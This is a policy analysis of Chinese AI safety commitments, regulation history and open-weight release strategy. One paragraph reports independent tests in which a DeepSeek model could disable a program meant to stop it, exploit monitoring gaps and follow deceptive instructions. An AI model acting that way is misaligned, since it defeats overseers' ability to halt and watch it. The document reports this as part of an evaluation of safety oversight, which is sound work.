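As of January 2026, nobody had checked the disclosures. CAICT had named testing and verification as the next step in July 2025, but half a year later it still described this as future work, in which industry could use test environments and cooperate with third parties to make sure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. CAICT thus in effect admitted that the 43 entries rested on the companies' word.

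CAICT tests models with a safety benchmark that more than thirty organisations helped to launch. The 2025 version has five parts, including one on frontier risks. But a benchmark score cannot show whether a company has a safety team with real authority, or whether it tested a model before release. CAICT writes that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate and that companies' ability to test their own models varies widely.

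CAICT would also be poorly placed to audit the companies. It wrote the commitments, recruited the signatories and runs the website where they report. In the preface to the January 2026 report, it thanks the signatories Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their guidance and support. The companies accept the "oversight of all stakeholders" in the opening paragraph of the commitments, but they set out no procedure for customers, foreign regulators or anyone else to exercise it. If CAICT verified the disclosures, that would be a real improvement, but it would not be external oversight, because the ministry controls CAICT.

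A few outsiders have tested the companies' products. In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group published independent tests of DeepSeek's latest model, which had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit gaps in its monitoring, and go along with deceptive instructions during long tasks. DeepSeek had promised to study such "uncontrollable elements", but not to fix them before release.

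### Independent gradings

The best-known outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, benchmark results and its survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They graded against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade.

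| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Overall, December 2025 | D (1.12) | D- (0.98) | D (1.02) | C+ (2.67) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
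| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The table includes Anthropic, which came first, for comparison. The rows for the six areas are from July 2026, and the numbers in brackets run from 0 to 4.3. Small changes between editions mean little, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, but DeepSeek lost more than half of its score. Weak safety practice is not unique to China, since France's Mistral finished last and Elon Musk's xAI also failed.

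The AIIA commitments did little to raise the companies' marks. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework, and reviewers could credit them with almost nothing in that area beyond signing shared commitments. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud got slightly better marks because they have dedicated safety teams, as the first commitment requires. Alibaba has a team for the Qwen models as well as the group's general security team. On the transparency commitment, reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions.

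The grades should be read cautiously because the institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and Chinese companies do much of their reporting to the state. They must promptly tell the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), but those reports are not public. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this. A company can score badly on openness even if the state supervises it closely, mostly on content.

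SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. It could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

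These figures show that outsiders can confirm pre-release testing in at most a handful of cases. They do not prove that companies broke their promises to test, because the companies could have tested in private. Many of the models must also be minor versions, some came out before December 2024, and two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, never signed the commitments.

### Convergence or compliance theatre

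Singer reads the commitments as a step towards foreign practice. He notes that China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration, and that it treats the two as complementary. A domestic set of safety promises could likewise have prepared companies to sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer hoped that more companies would do so, but only MiniMax and 01.AI did.

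The evidence for convergence is stronger among research institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 models for the dangers in its framework, using Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers notes that the methods and the risks studied had come closer to British and American work. Several American developers have moved a little towards the Chinese commitments by weakening their own pledges to stop at a threshold.

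On the other reading, the commitments are for show, and companies sign what a ministry's institute puts in front of them, supply a few paragraphs when asked, and carry on as before. The generic disclosures and lack of verification fit this reading well. So do the companies' incentives, since signing earns them goodwill with CAICT, whose test scores help them win customers, and loses them no sales. The commitments were also aimed partly at a foreign audience. The Chinese text of the 2025 framework refers to winning the trust of society, while the English version in the same announcement refers to "the trust of the international community".

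Several of the companies have safety teams, and CAICT asked the companies after a few months what they had done, which the British and South Korean governments never visibly did with Zhipu. "Theatre" is therefore too strong a word for some of the commitments. They are better described as a reporting channel between companies and a ministry, with a public summary attached. They give Beijing information about its developers but tell outsiders very little. They also don't address foreign inspection. Even the new promise on international cooperation covers only dialogue and the exchange of experience, so a company could keep it in full without giving a foreign evaluator access to an unreleased model.

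The ministry can later turn a promise made under its guidance into a rule, an effect a purely private pledge would lack. According to Singer, this happened after the alliance's earlier self-discipline pact. The prospect of binding rules may matter more to the signatories than any grade from abroad.

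## How company pledges and objections have fed into binding rules inside China

According to Singer, the work that AIIA working groups did on a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 "formed the foundation" for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, Chinese companies can help shape binding rules years before a regulator publishes a draft. They can also object to a published draft, as they did in 2023 with the rules on generative AI. Either kind of episode is better evidence of company influence than a signature on a pledge, because anyone can compare the earlier and later texts.

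### The pledge of 2019–2020

The Cyberspace Administration started this work, not the industry. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reconstructs the sequence from state media, a slide deck on the AIIA's website and conversations with advisers to the people who drafted the rules.

The process began with Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, which used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not try to instil values in its users. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, publicly disagreed. In September 2017 its website ran articles criticising recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and the last article called on companies to discipline themselves and on the government to improve the rules. ByteDance tried to ease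 the criticism in January 2018 by holding an event on algorithm transparency, but in April the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

Deepfakes became an issue in February 2019, when a clip from an old television series went viral after an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's.

Early that year the Cyberspace Administration told the AIIA to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee. CAICT led it, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and invited academics, think tanks and the leading platform companies to its workshops. The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". This seems to be a different text from the AIIA's general 2019 pact on AI,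 although Singer doesn't distinguish between them in a short account.

The committee also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance, and by 2020 the AIIA was offering a certificate for news recommendation. The certificate gave companies an indication of where regulation was heading and helped them sell to government buyers, though it did not give them full legal protection. The committee made less progress on deepfakes. In January 2020 it asked companies for recommendations and for descriptions of software that made or detected deepfakes, and it began developing tests for detection tools.

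In late 2019, before the committee had finished, the regulator issued two binding regulations, one on online audio and video and one on online content in general. They required companies to label deceptive deepfakes conspicuously, promote "positive" content and respect users' right to make selections, though nobody explained what that right meant in practice. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a list of subjects for internet legislation over the next five years. The regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and brought the final version into force in March 2022. The rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023.

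Parts of the pledge have clear counterparts in the 2022 rules. Companies had promised to respect users' right to choose, and the rules let users turn off recommendations and delete the tags that platforms attach to them. Companies had also promised a positive online culture, and the rules require them to "actively transmit positive energy". But the regulator had already included rough versions of both in its December 2019 content regulation, so the companies may simply have promised what the regulator wanted.

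Other provisions came from elsewhere. The rules protect delivery workers whose pay and schedules are set by an algorithm. Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that this protection was a response to the public outcry over a magazine exposé in September 2020. The market regulator co-signed the final text and was probably behind its ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. The rules also created the algorithm registry, which Sheehan considers their most consequential feature. A Chinese legal scholar had proposed one in 2016, and during the consultations another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

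"Foundation" is therefore too strong a word. Sheehan writes more cautiously that the committee gave the regulator a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible rules, and gave outsiders a preview. The link looks real but modest for recommendation algorithms, and weaker for deepfakes, where the committee mostly gathered information. In both cases the companies were answering a request from the regulator, which could consult more than a hundred other experts on a single regulation.

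The best reason to take Singer's comparison seriously is that the arrangement has lasted. In September 2023 the AIIA founded a committee on AI safety and security under Shi Lin, the CAICT official who had led the earlier committee. In December 2024 the alliance published the AIIA commitments.

### Tencent and the term "deep synthesis"

The clearest mark a company left on these early rules is the term "deep synthesis". Tencent's in-house policy institute proposed it in a May 2020 report to replace "deepfake", which it argued was unscientific and stigmatised a useful technology. Tencent owns games, a film studio and streaming services, and stood to gain a great deal from AI-generated content. The institute's researchers acknowledged the dangers of fraud and election interference but urged governments not to rush into regulation.

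State media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the regulator's January 2022 draft used "deep synthesis" throughout. Sheehan could not establish how the wording changed. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for the new term, or it may have spread among the experts whom the regulator consulted.

Tencent may also have ended up with a broader regulation than it wanted. To show how useful the technology was, its researchers had included AI-generated text and image enhancement in their definition, and the regulator adopted a similarly broad one. A regulation that began as a response to face-swapping came to cover nearly every kind of AI-generated content. The regulator and two ministries signed it five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and on paper it covered chatbots. Sheehan acknowledges that the regulator may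 have planned a broad scope anyway.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

ChatGPT nevertheless prompted new rules. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Seven agencies signed the final interim measures on 10 July. The comparison below uses two translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

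| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Responsibility | Provider is responsible as producer of the generated content | Provider is responsible as a producer of online information content |
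| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model or take similar steps within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | All services to the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No separate provision | Exempt if the mainland public has no access |
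| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most to developers. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, so no company could have met the April standard. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) describes the result as closer to a negligence standard, under which a provider is at fault if it did too little to prevent errors, not simply because its model gave a wrong answer.

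Companies gained less on liability. Both the draft and the final measures hold a provider responsible as a producer. The final wording borrows a category from the content regulation of December 2019, which gives lawyers some basis for interpreting it. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, still consider the scope unclear, because that regulation was about people who create and publish content, whereas a chatbot produces content when a user prompts it. Providers must now sign agreements with registered users that set out each side's rights and duties, but they cannot use these to shift all responsibility to the user. The fine dropped from the draft was small for a company like Baidu, and the measures still refer to other laws with penalties of their own.

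Angela Zhang calls the exemption for research and internal use extremely important. It covers companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a bank's internal assistant falls outside the measures. In DigiChina's English translation, the earlier draft seems to apply to research and development as such. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, written while the regulator was still considering comments, argue that this translation is misleading and that the draft applied only to developers who also offered a service to the public. The Chinese wording supports them. On that reading, the exemption clarified the draft's scope more than it narrowed it.

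The exemption also leaves a gap in the coverage of extreme risks. Under these measures, a company can, without an assessment or filing, train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally or offer it as a service only to customers abroad. Other laws may still apply.

The Cyberspace Administration gave up little that it needed for control. Services must uphold "core socialist values", and the influential ones must still file. Providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request, and supply technical and data support. Sun and Zeng consider this stricter than the draft, which would have required only a description. In return, the final text requires officials to keep commercial secrets confidential. Companies would presumably want at least as much confidentiality from a foreign inspector.

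### Who got the text changed

The most specific evidence comes from academics. Seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring a security assessment only for services with a real capacity to shape opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes roundtables and articles in which scholars suggested further changes to soften the draft. Sun and Zeng report that lawyers and industry representatives also publicly doubted whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of data from the open internet.

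The evidence that companies influenced the rules is weaker. According to the Carnegie Endowment, major technology companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had an obvious motive, since it had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft appeared. But Carnegie mentions the lobbying only in passing, and it is unclear which officials Baidu approached or what wording it wanted. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other AI companies among those who gave feedback, along with research institutes attached to the industry ministry and other authorities. They write only that several revisions "appear attributable" to this feedback.

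Ministries had the power to insist on changes. Angela Zhang describes the science ministry, the industry ministry and the NDRC as counterweights to the Cyberspace Administration, and sees the final text as a compromise after intense negotiations. The text partly supports this. The NDRC is listed second among the signatories, a sign of rank in the Chinese system. The drafters added to the legal basis the law on scientific and technological progress, which the science ministry oversees. They also added articles that promote computing infrastructure and shared training data, and one that encourages China to take part in writing international rules on generative AI. Three months later, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative.

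The timetable doesn't show who had the decisive influence on the final text. The Cyberspace Administration approved its text internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the consultation closed. Either it accepted most of the objections quickly, or the other agencies obtained changes in the seven weeks before they signed.

The state of the economy probably explains why objections worked in 2023. Growth had fallen to about 3 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment passed 21 per cent in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The government also needed to reassure investors after its crackdown on technology companies. Companies had seemed to have much less influence during that crackdown. In November 2020, the day after financial regulators published draft lending rules, Ant Group had to suspend what would have been the largest share offering in history. But some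 years earlier, when Beijing was keen on online shopping, intensive lobbying had removed most of the eight data-protection provisions in the first draft of the E-Commerce Law. Companies seem to get their way when they ask for something the leadership already wants for economic reasons. It would be hard to show that Baidu alone changed any line of the 2023 measures.

Companies had won a vaguer regulation, but regulators then took back some of what they had conceded. They began accepting a company's filing only once they were satisfied with its model. In October 2023 a standards body published a draft with numerical tests. Objectionable material had to stay below 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive questions had to be acceptable. The Carnegie Endowment considers the technical standards highly burdensome but thinks they gave developers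 a clearer way to comply.

Draft rules on companion chatbots have since drawn similar complaints. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a critique by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, who accepted that such chatbots are a high-risk area but expected AI companies to object collectively to the heavy obligations.

### The slow course of a general AI law

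In May 2023, while the generative AI measures were still in preparation, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed drafting a general AI law among its legislative priorities, according to *China*, a note on the measures by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Carnegie Endowment sees the law's delay as part of the same shift toward promoting development that softened the measures. There is no evidence that companies blocked the law, though the delay suited those that already found the rules burdensome.

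Scholars meanwhile wrote their own drafts, which differ in ways that matter to companies. Sun and Zeng point out that a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences does not seem to be limited to public services, so it could reach the research and internal use that the interim measures had just exempted. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang, Yang and other academics, would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases and would protect content made with AI, but it would also make developers, providers and users liable for misuse in specified situations. Zhang is Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who headed an analysis of the 2023 measures with the argument that a failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. Academics can evidently favour much of what companies want without acting for them, which makes it even harder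 to isolate the companies' influence.

By 2026 the official language had become broader and less specific. In March Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation and improve the law on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The promise of comprehensive legislation appears in the preface to the State Council's plan, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The legislature's own agenda leads with bills on road traffic, teachers, social assistance, healthcare and childcare, not AI, according to Xinhua's summary in *China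 outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026).

The NDRC's promise of 3 November 2026 to speed up the work is therefore the latest of several. It may carry more weight than the others because it came from the agency that gained influence in the 2023 compromise and whose main task is growth. Companies would probably find the NDRC a more sympathetic drafter than the Cyberspace Administration, but it is uncertain which of the two will do the drafting.

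A general law would also be the obvious place for duties that the narrow rules leave out, such as testing a powerful model before a company uses it internally. The interim measures give Chinese regulators no right to examine a model that a company keeps to itself, and Beijing could hardly offer foreign inspectors more access than its own officials have. If companies persuade the drafters to keep the exemption for research and internal use, they will also make an international inspection scheme harder to carry out, whether or not they intend to.

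### The agent pacts of 2026

Companies have signed two pacts on AI agents. In July 2026 the China Internet Association, an industry body, released one on how agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's Volcengine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). An agent that books journeys or answers messages needs access to far more personal data than a chatbot does, so companies have a commercial reason to reassure potential users.

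On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, twenty organisations led by CAICT, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes eight measures. Roughly half are about protection, covering trust in agents, defences against attack, internal governance and users' rights. The rest would help build a market through shared infrastructure, agents that work across platforms, use in industry and wide access. The founding companies promise to go first and to accept oversight by industry associations and the public. The companies do not mention foreign evaluators, and none of the eight measures commits a company to hold back an agent that fails a safety test.

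The pacts resemble the 2019–2020 pledge. CAICT again leads one of them, large platform companies take part, and the subjects include personal data and users' rights. By 2026 regulators had already begun to write rules that touch on agents, and in 2019 the regulator likewise issued binding rules while the committee was still at work.

The Cyberspace Administration commissioned the 2019 work because it wanted to regulate, but nothing in the reports on the agent pacts points to a similar order. CAICT's parent ministry is more interested in a working market for agents than in controlling content, so the convention may lead first to technical standards, especially on how agents from different companies connect. The data pact is more likely to lead to binding rules, because China's Personal Information Protection Law already applies to the companies and a regulator would only have to spell out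 what the law means for agents.

At the earlier pace, such rules could take two years or more. A CAICT certificate for trustworthy agents would be an early sign of them, because the AIIA was offering its certificate for news recommendation by 2020, at least several months before the Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

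## Why DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish their model weights

China enforces its AI rules mostly through the companies that run AI services, so an order to a developer does not affect people who run its published weights on their own machines. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their best models, mostly for commercial reasons.

### What R1 changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason step by step. The Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. DeepSeek chose a licence for R1 that allows almost any use, whereas for V3, released a month earlier, it had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

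ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated Chinese profile from 2024, describes DeepSeek as the only one of seven leading start-ups that had chosen open source without raising capital or fully considering how to make money. After DeepSeek released R1, the others saw that a little-known company could become world-famous by publishing its model weights.

DeepSeek's R1 led Zhipu to change course. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, according to Li Zixuan, who runs product and generative AI strategy there. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li said R1 made the leadership realise that Zhipu could become well known for an open model and still earn money from its API, the paid service that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's servers. Li said a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite".

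Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also changed his mind. In March 2024 he thought that giving away a leading model would probably be irrational and that only companies that had fallen behind would do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang called the decision a mixture of conviction and market tactics, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from an Indian think tank (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026). Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Hugging Face (2026), the American platform from which many developers download open models, counted no Baidu releases on its site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

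Yang's earlier view still explains a good deal. Chinese developers were behind the American leaders, so they had less to lose by publishing their model weights. If one of them took a clear lead, it would have less reason to publish.

### How a company earns money from a free model

Developers need chips to train a model and more chips to run it for users. The number needed to run it grows with the number of users, and Chinese companies have trouble getting enough. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least 350 billion dollars in AI in 2025, against less than 40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another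 estimate puts the Chinese figure at up to 98 billion.

Liang's remarks come from a transcript that began circulating in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which translates part of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. But days after the remarks spread, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding round, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). The suspension makes a complete forgery unlikely, though individual sentences may be wrong.

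A company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone loses little when others host its model. An expert interviewed by Scientific American said Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access after other companies start offering Kimi K3. The expert thinks limited computing power makes open weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain why companies release them.

Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of computing power matters much. They point to idle capacity in Chinese data centres, and to Alibaba, which has the country's largest cloud business and has also released the weights of more models than any other Chinese company. Alibaba's example does show that a shortage cannot be the main reason for every company. The argument about idle capacity is weaker, because the analysis they cite dates from June 2025. A year later Liang still described computing power as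 the biggest constraint, according to *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

Publishing also builds a company's reputation, which helps it attract staff and money. Meinhardt and colleagues found that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad, so a company that lets them publish is presumably a more attractive employer. There are no hiring figures to measure this effect. Open release did not deter DeepSeek's investors. The company had published all its models since R1 when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about 7.4 billion dollars) in its first outside funding round, at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. According to a transcript translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026), Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself and Tencent 10 billion. The national AI investment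 fund contributed 1 billion, which at that valuation buys roughly a quarter of one per cent of the company.

DeepSeek's income comes mainly from business customers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that companies running DeepSeek's models on their own machines pay it nothing, so the revenue must come from those that prefer to buy access. Liang hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026, and he thought selling API access alone could support a listed company if technical progress stopped. He also expected so many Chinese developers to compete that none could earn unusually high profits. If he is right, exclusive ownership of a model is worth little, and the company that runs it at the lowest cost does best.

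In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, an annotated translation (Wu, 2026), Liang argued that openness had not left DeepSeek worse off and had perhaps even helped. Nobody can check this, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have earned if it had kept its weights closed. Liang was also pitching to investors, which gave him a reason to present openness favorably.

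Chinese companies also publish their weights to win customers abroad. Li said that Zhipu had to be open to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American company that runs a GLM model on its own servers sends no data to Zhipu, and Zhipu cannot cut off its access. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Yang gave the example of a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on top of Kimi K2. Such a customer might never have bought access to a closed Chinese model, although running the weights locally does not resolve every American objection to Chinese AI.

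Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software most AI developers write their programs for. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei can adapt its software to the model without waiting for the developer. Liang told investors that domestic products were quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and by Liang's account DeepSeek bought them mainly to support a domestic supply. Developers who depend on foreign chips have good reason to want an alternative, but the whole industry shares this benefit, so it probably matters more to Beijing than to any one company.

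Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, Alibaba can also profit from open models by renting out computers, which people who build on its free Qwen models often need. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has argued that open models increase demand for AI and thus for the computing power to run it. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the quarter to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of the AI part of that growth to developers who used Qwen.

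### How far the models have spread

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads and American developers for 15.8 per cent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In March 2026, Hugging Face put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 per cent. The two figures for the Chinese share differ so much that they probably measure different things.

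The lead had grown by August 2026. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models since the start of the year, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a notice from a Chinese trade promotion body. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads, which CCPIT describes as a cumulative total for all platforms, but *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes as the total for the past six months. Alibaba also claims that others have made more than 300,000 models by altering Qwen.

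Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and small models are the most popular. The median open model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, while Alibaba's flagship of August 2026 has 2.4 trillion. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, reflect use better. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Chinese open models handled 1.2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent a year later. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models before choosing one, so they are not typical users.

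### ByteDance, Alibaba and the arguments inside companies

ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, but it publishes other models and increased its releases on Hugging Face at least eightfold in 2025. It probably keeps Doubao closed because, unlike DeepSeek, it already reaches a huge audience through its own apps and doesn't need an open model to become known, and because it can afford far more chips than DeepSeek.

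Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing its weights. It published most of the Qwen family but kept its largest model, Qwen 3 Max, for paying customers. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 of a dispute between the company's technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's chief technology officer. The next flagship, Qwen-3.7, was also closed. *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that Alibaba promised on 19 July to make its successor open and published the weights on 13 August, the first time it had done so for a model in its top "Max" tier.

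*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in The Strategist, which an Australian security think tank publishes, suggests that Alibaba reversed itself because Xi Jinping had praised "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai a few days earlier. That is plausible, but the timing also fits a response to Alibaba's competitor Moonshot, which had presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, with open weights to follow.

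Moonshot is divided. According to that article, its technicians said in May 2026 that the research team favoured open models, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Beijing seems content to let companies decide. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference supports open source but asks governments to respect "enterprise's independent choices" on questions such as intellectual property. The Strategist also notes that Xi's slogan is much older than today's chatbots and can refer to chips, data or research as well as weights. He therefore did not promise that China's strongest models would stay open.

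Because of these differences, there is no single industry position on regulation for Beijing to adopt or resist. A ban on publishing the most capable models would take away Moonshot's main way of reaching foreign customers but barely affect ByteDance. Alibaba's managers might even welcome a ban, since it would settle their argument with the technical team and stop rivals from undercutting them with free models.

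### One dangerous ability, two kinds of release

If researchers discovered only after launch that a Chinese model could break into water utilities' control systems with almost no help from its user, the authorities' options would depend mainly on whether the weights were already public.

| Order | Model offered only online | Model already downloaded worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop access | The developer switches the service off for everyone | The developer's service stops, but other copies keep running |
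| Correct the model | The developer replaces it for all users | The developer publishes a new version that nobody has to install |
| Filter requests | The developer adds a filter on its servers | Filters work only with hosts that a government can reach |
| Find out who misused it | The developer searches its logs | Each host has its own logs, and private users may have none |
| Delete the model | The developer deletes its copies or locks them away | Chinese platforms can remove the files, but private copies remain |
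| Let an inspector confirm the result | Possible with access to the developer's servers and records | Impossible for all copies, because nobody has a list of them |

In the first case, the Cyberspace Administration has one company to deal with. It could order a complete shutdown or, for example, restrict the model to vetted security firms. If China had agreed to let inspectors in, an international inspector could check the result by sending the dangerous request to the corrected service, and could search the records for earlier misuse. The inspector might miss continued use inside the company or a stolen copy of the weights, but would at least know where to look.

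Chinese authorities still have some power at home after a model's weights are public. According to the newsletter China Policy, they can penalise the operators of Chinese open-source platforms for failing to remove problematic models promptly. But Alibaba's ModelScope, the Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face, has around 170,000 models, while Hugging Face has more than 2 million. To have a model removed from Hugging Face, Beijing would have to ask the American company to delete it or ask Washington to order the deletion. Even a quick deletion would come late, because interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. By then, independent developers have often shrunk the model to fit smaller computers, altered it and uploaded it again under other names.

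At a May 2026 discussion convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the concern that nobody can trace published weights once others have modified and shared them.

In an interview with Cheung and Wang, a senior engineer at Zhipu played down the danger of publishing weights. The engineer argued that hardly anyone has the hardware to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. The point about hardware is partly right, because a model with trillions of parameters will not run on a home computer, so pressure on the big cloud companies would stop many users. But a criminal group can rent hardware for a few days, and a successful attack on a water utility doesn't require millions of users. The engineer was also thinking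 of threats to China, but the utility could be in any country.

A government can promise other governments that its companies will stop publishing a certain kind of model, but it can't promise to withdraw models that are already published.

### What remains possible before publication

Kotasthane and colleagues compare weights with chips. Chips are physical objects, so a government can license their sale and check who ends up with them. Any number of people can copy a file of weights without leaving a trace, so controls have to apply at the moment of release. The authorities or the company can still do several things at that point:

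- They can test the model, including after deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards.
- They can offer it online first and publish the weights months later, or never.
- They can publish a smaller version and keep the strongest for customers whose identity they have checked.
- They can publish the model without the software and specialised training that let it act as an agent.

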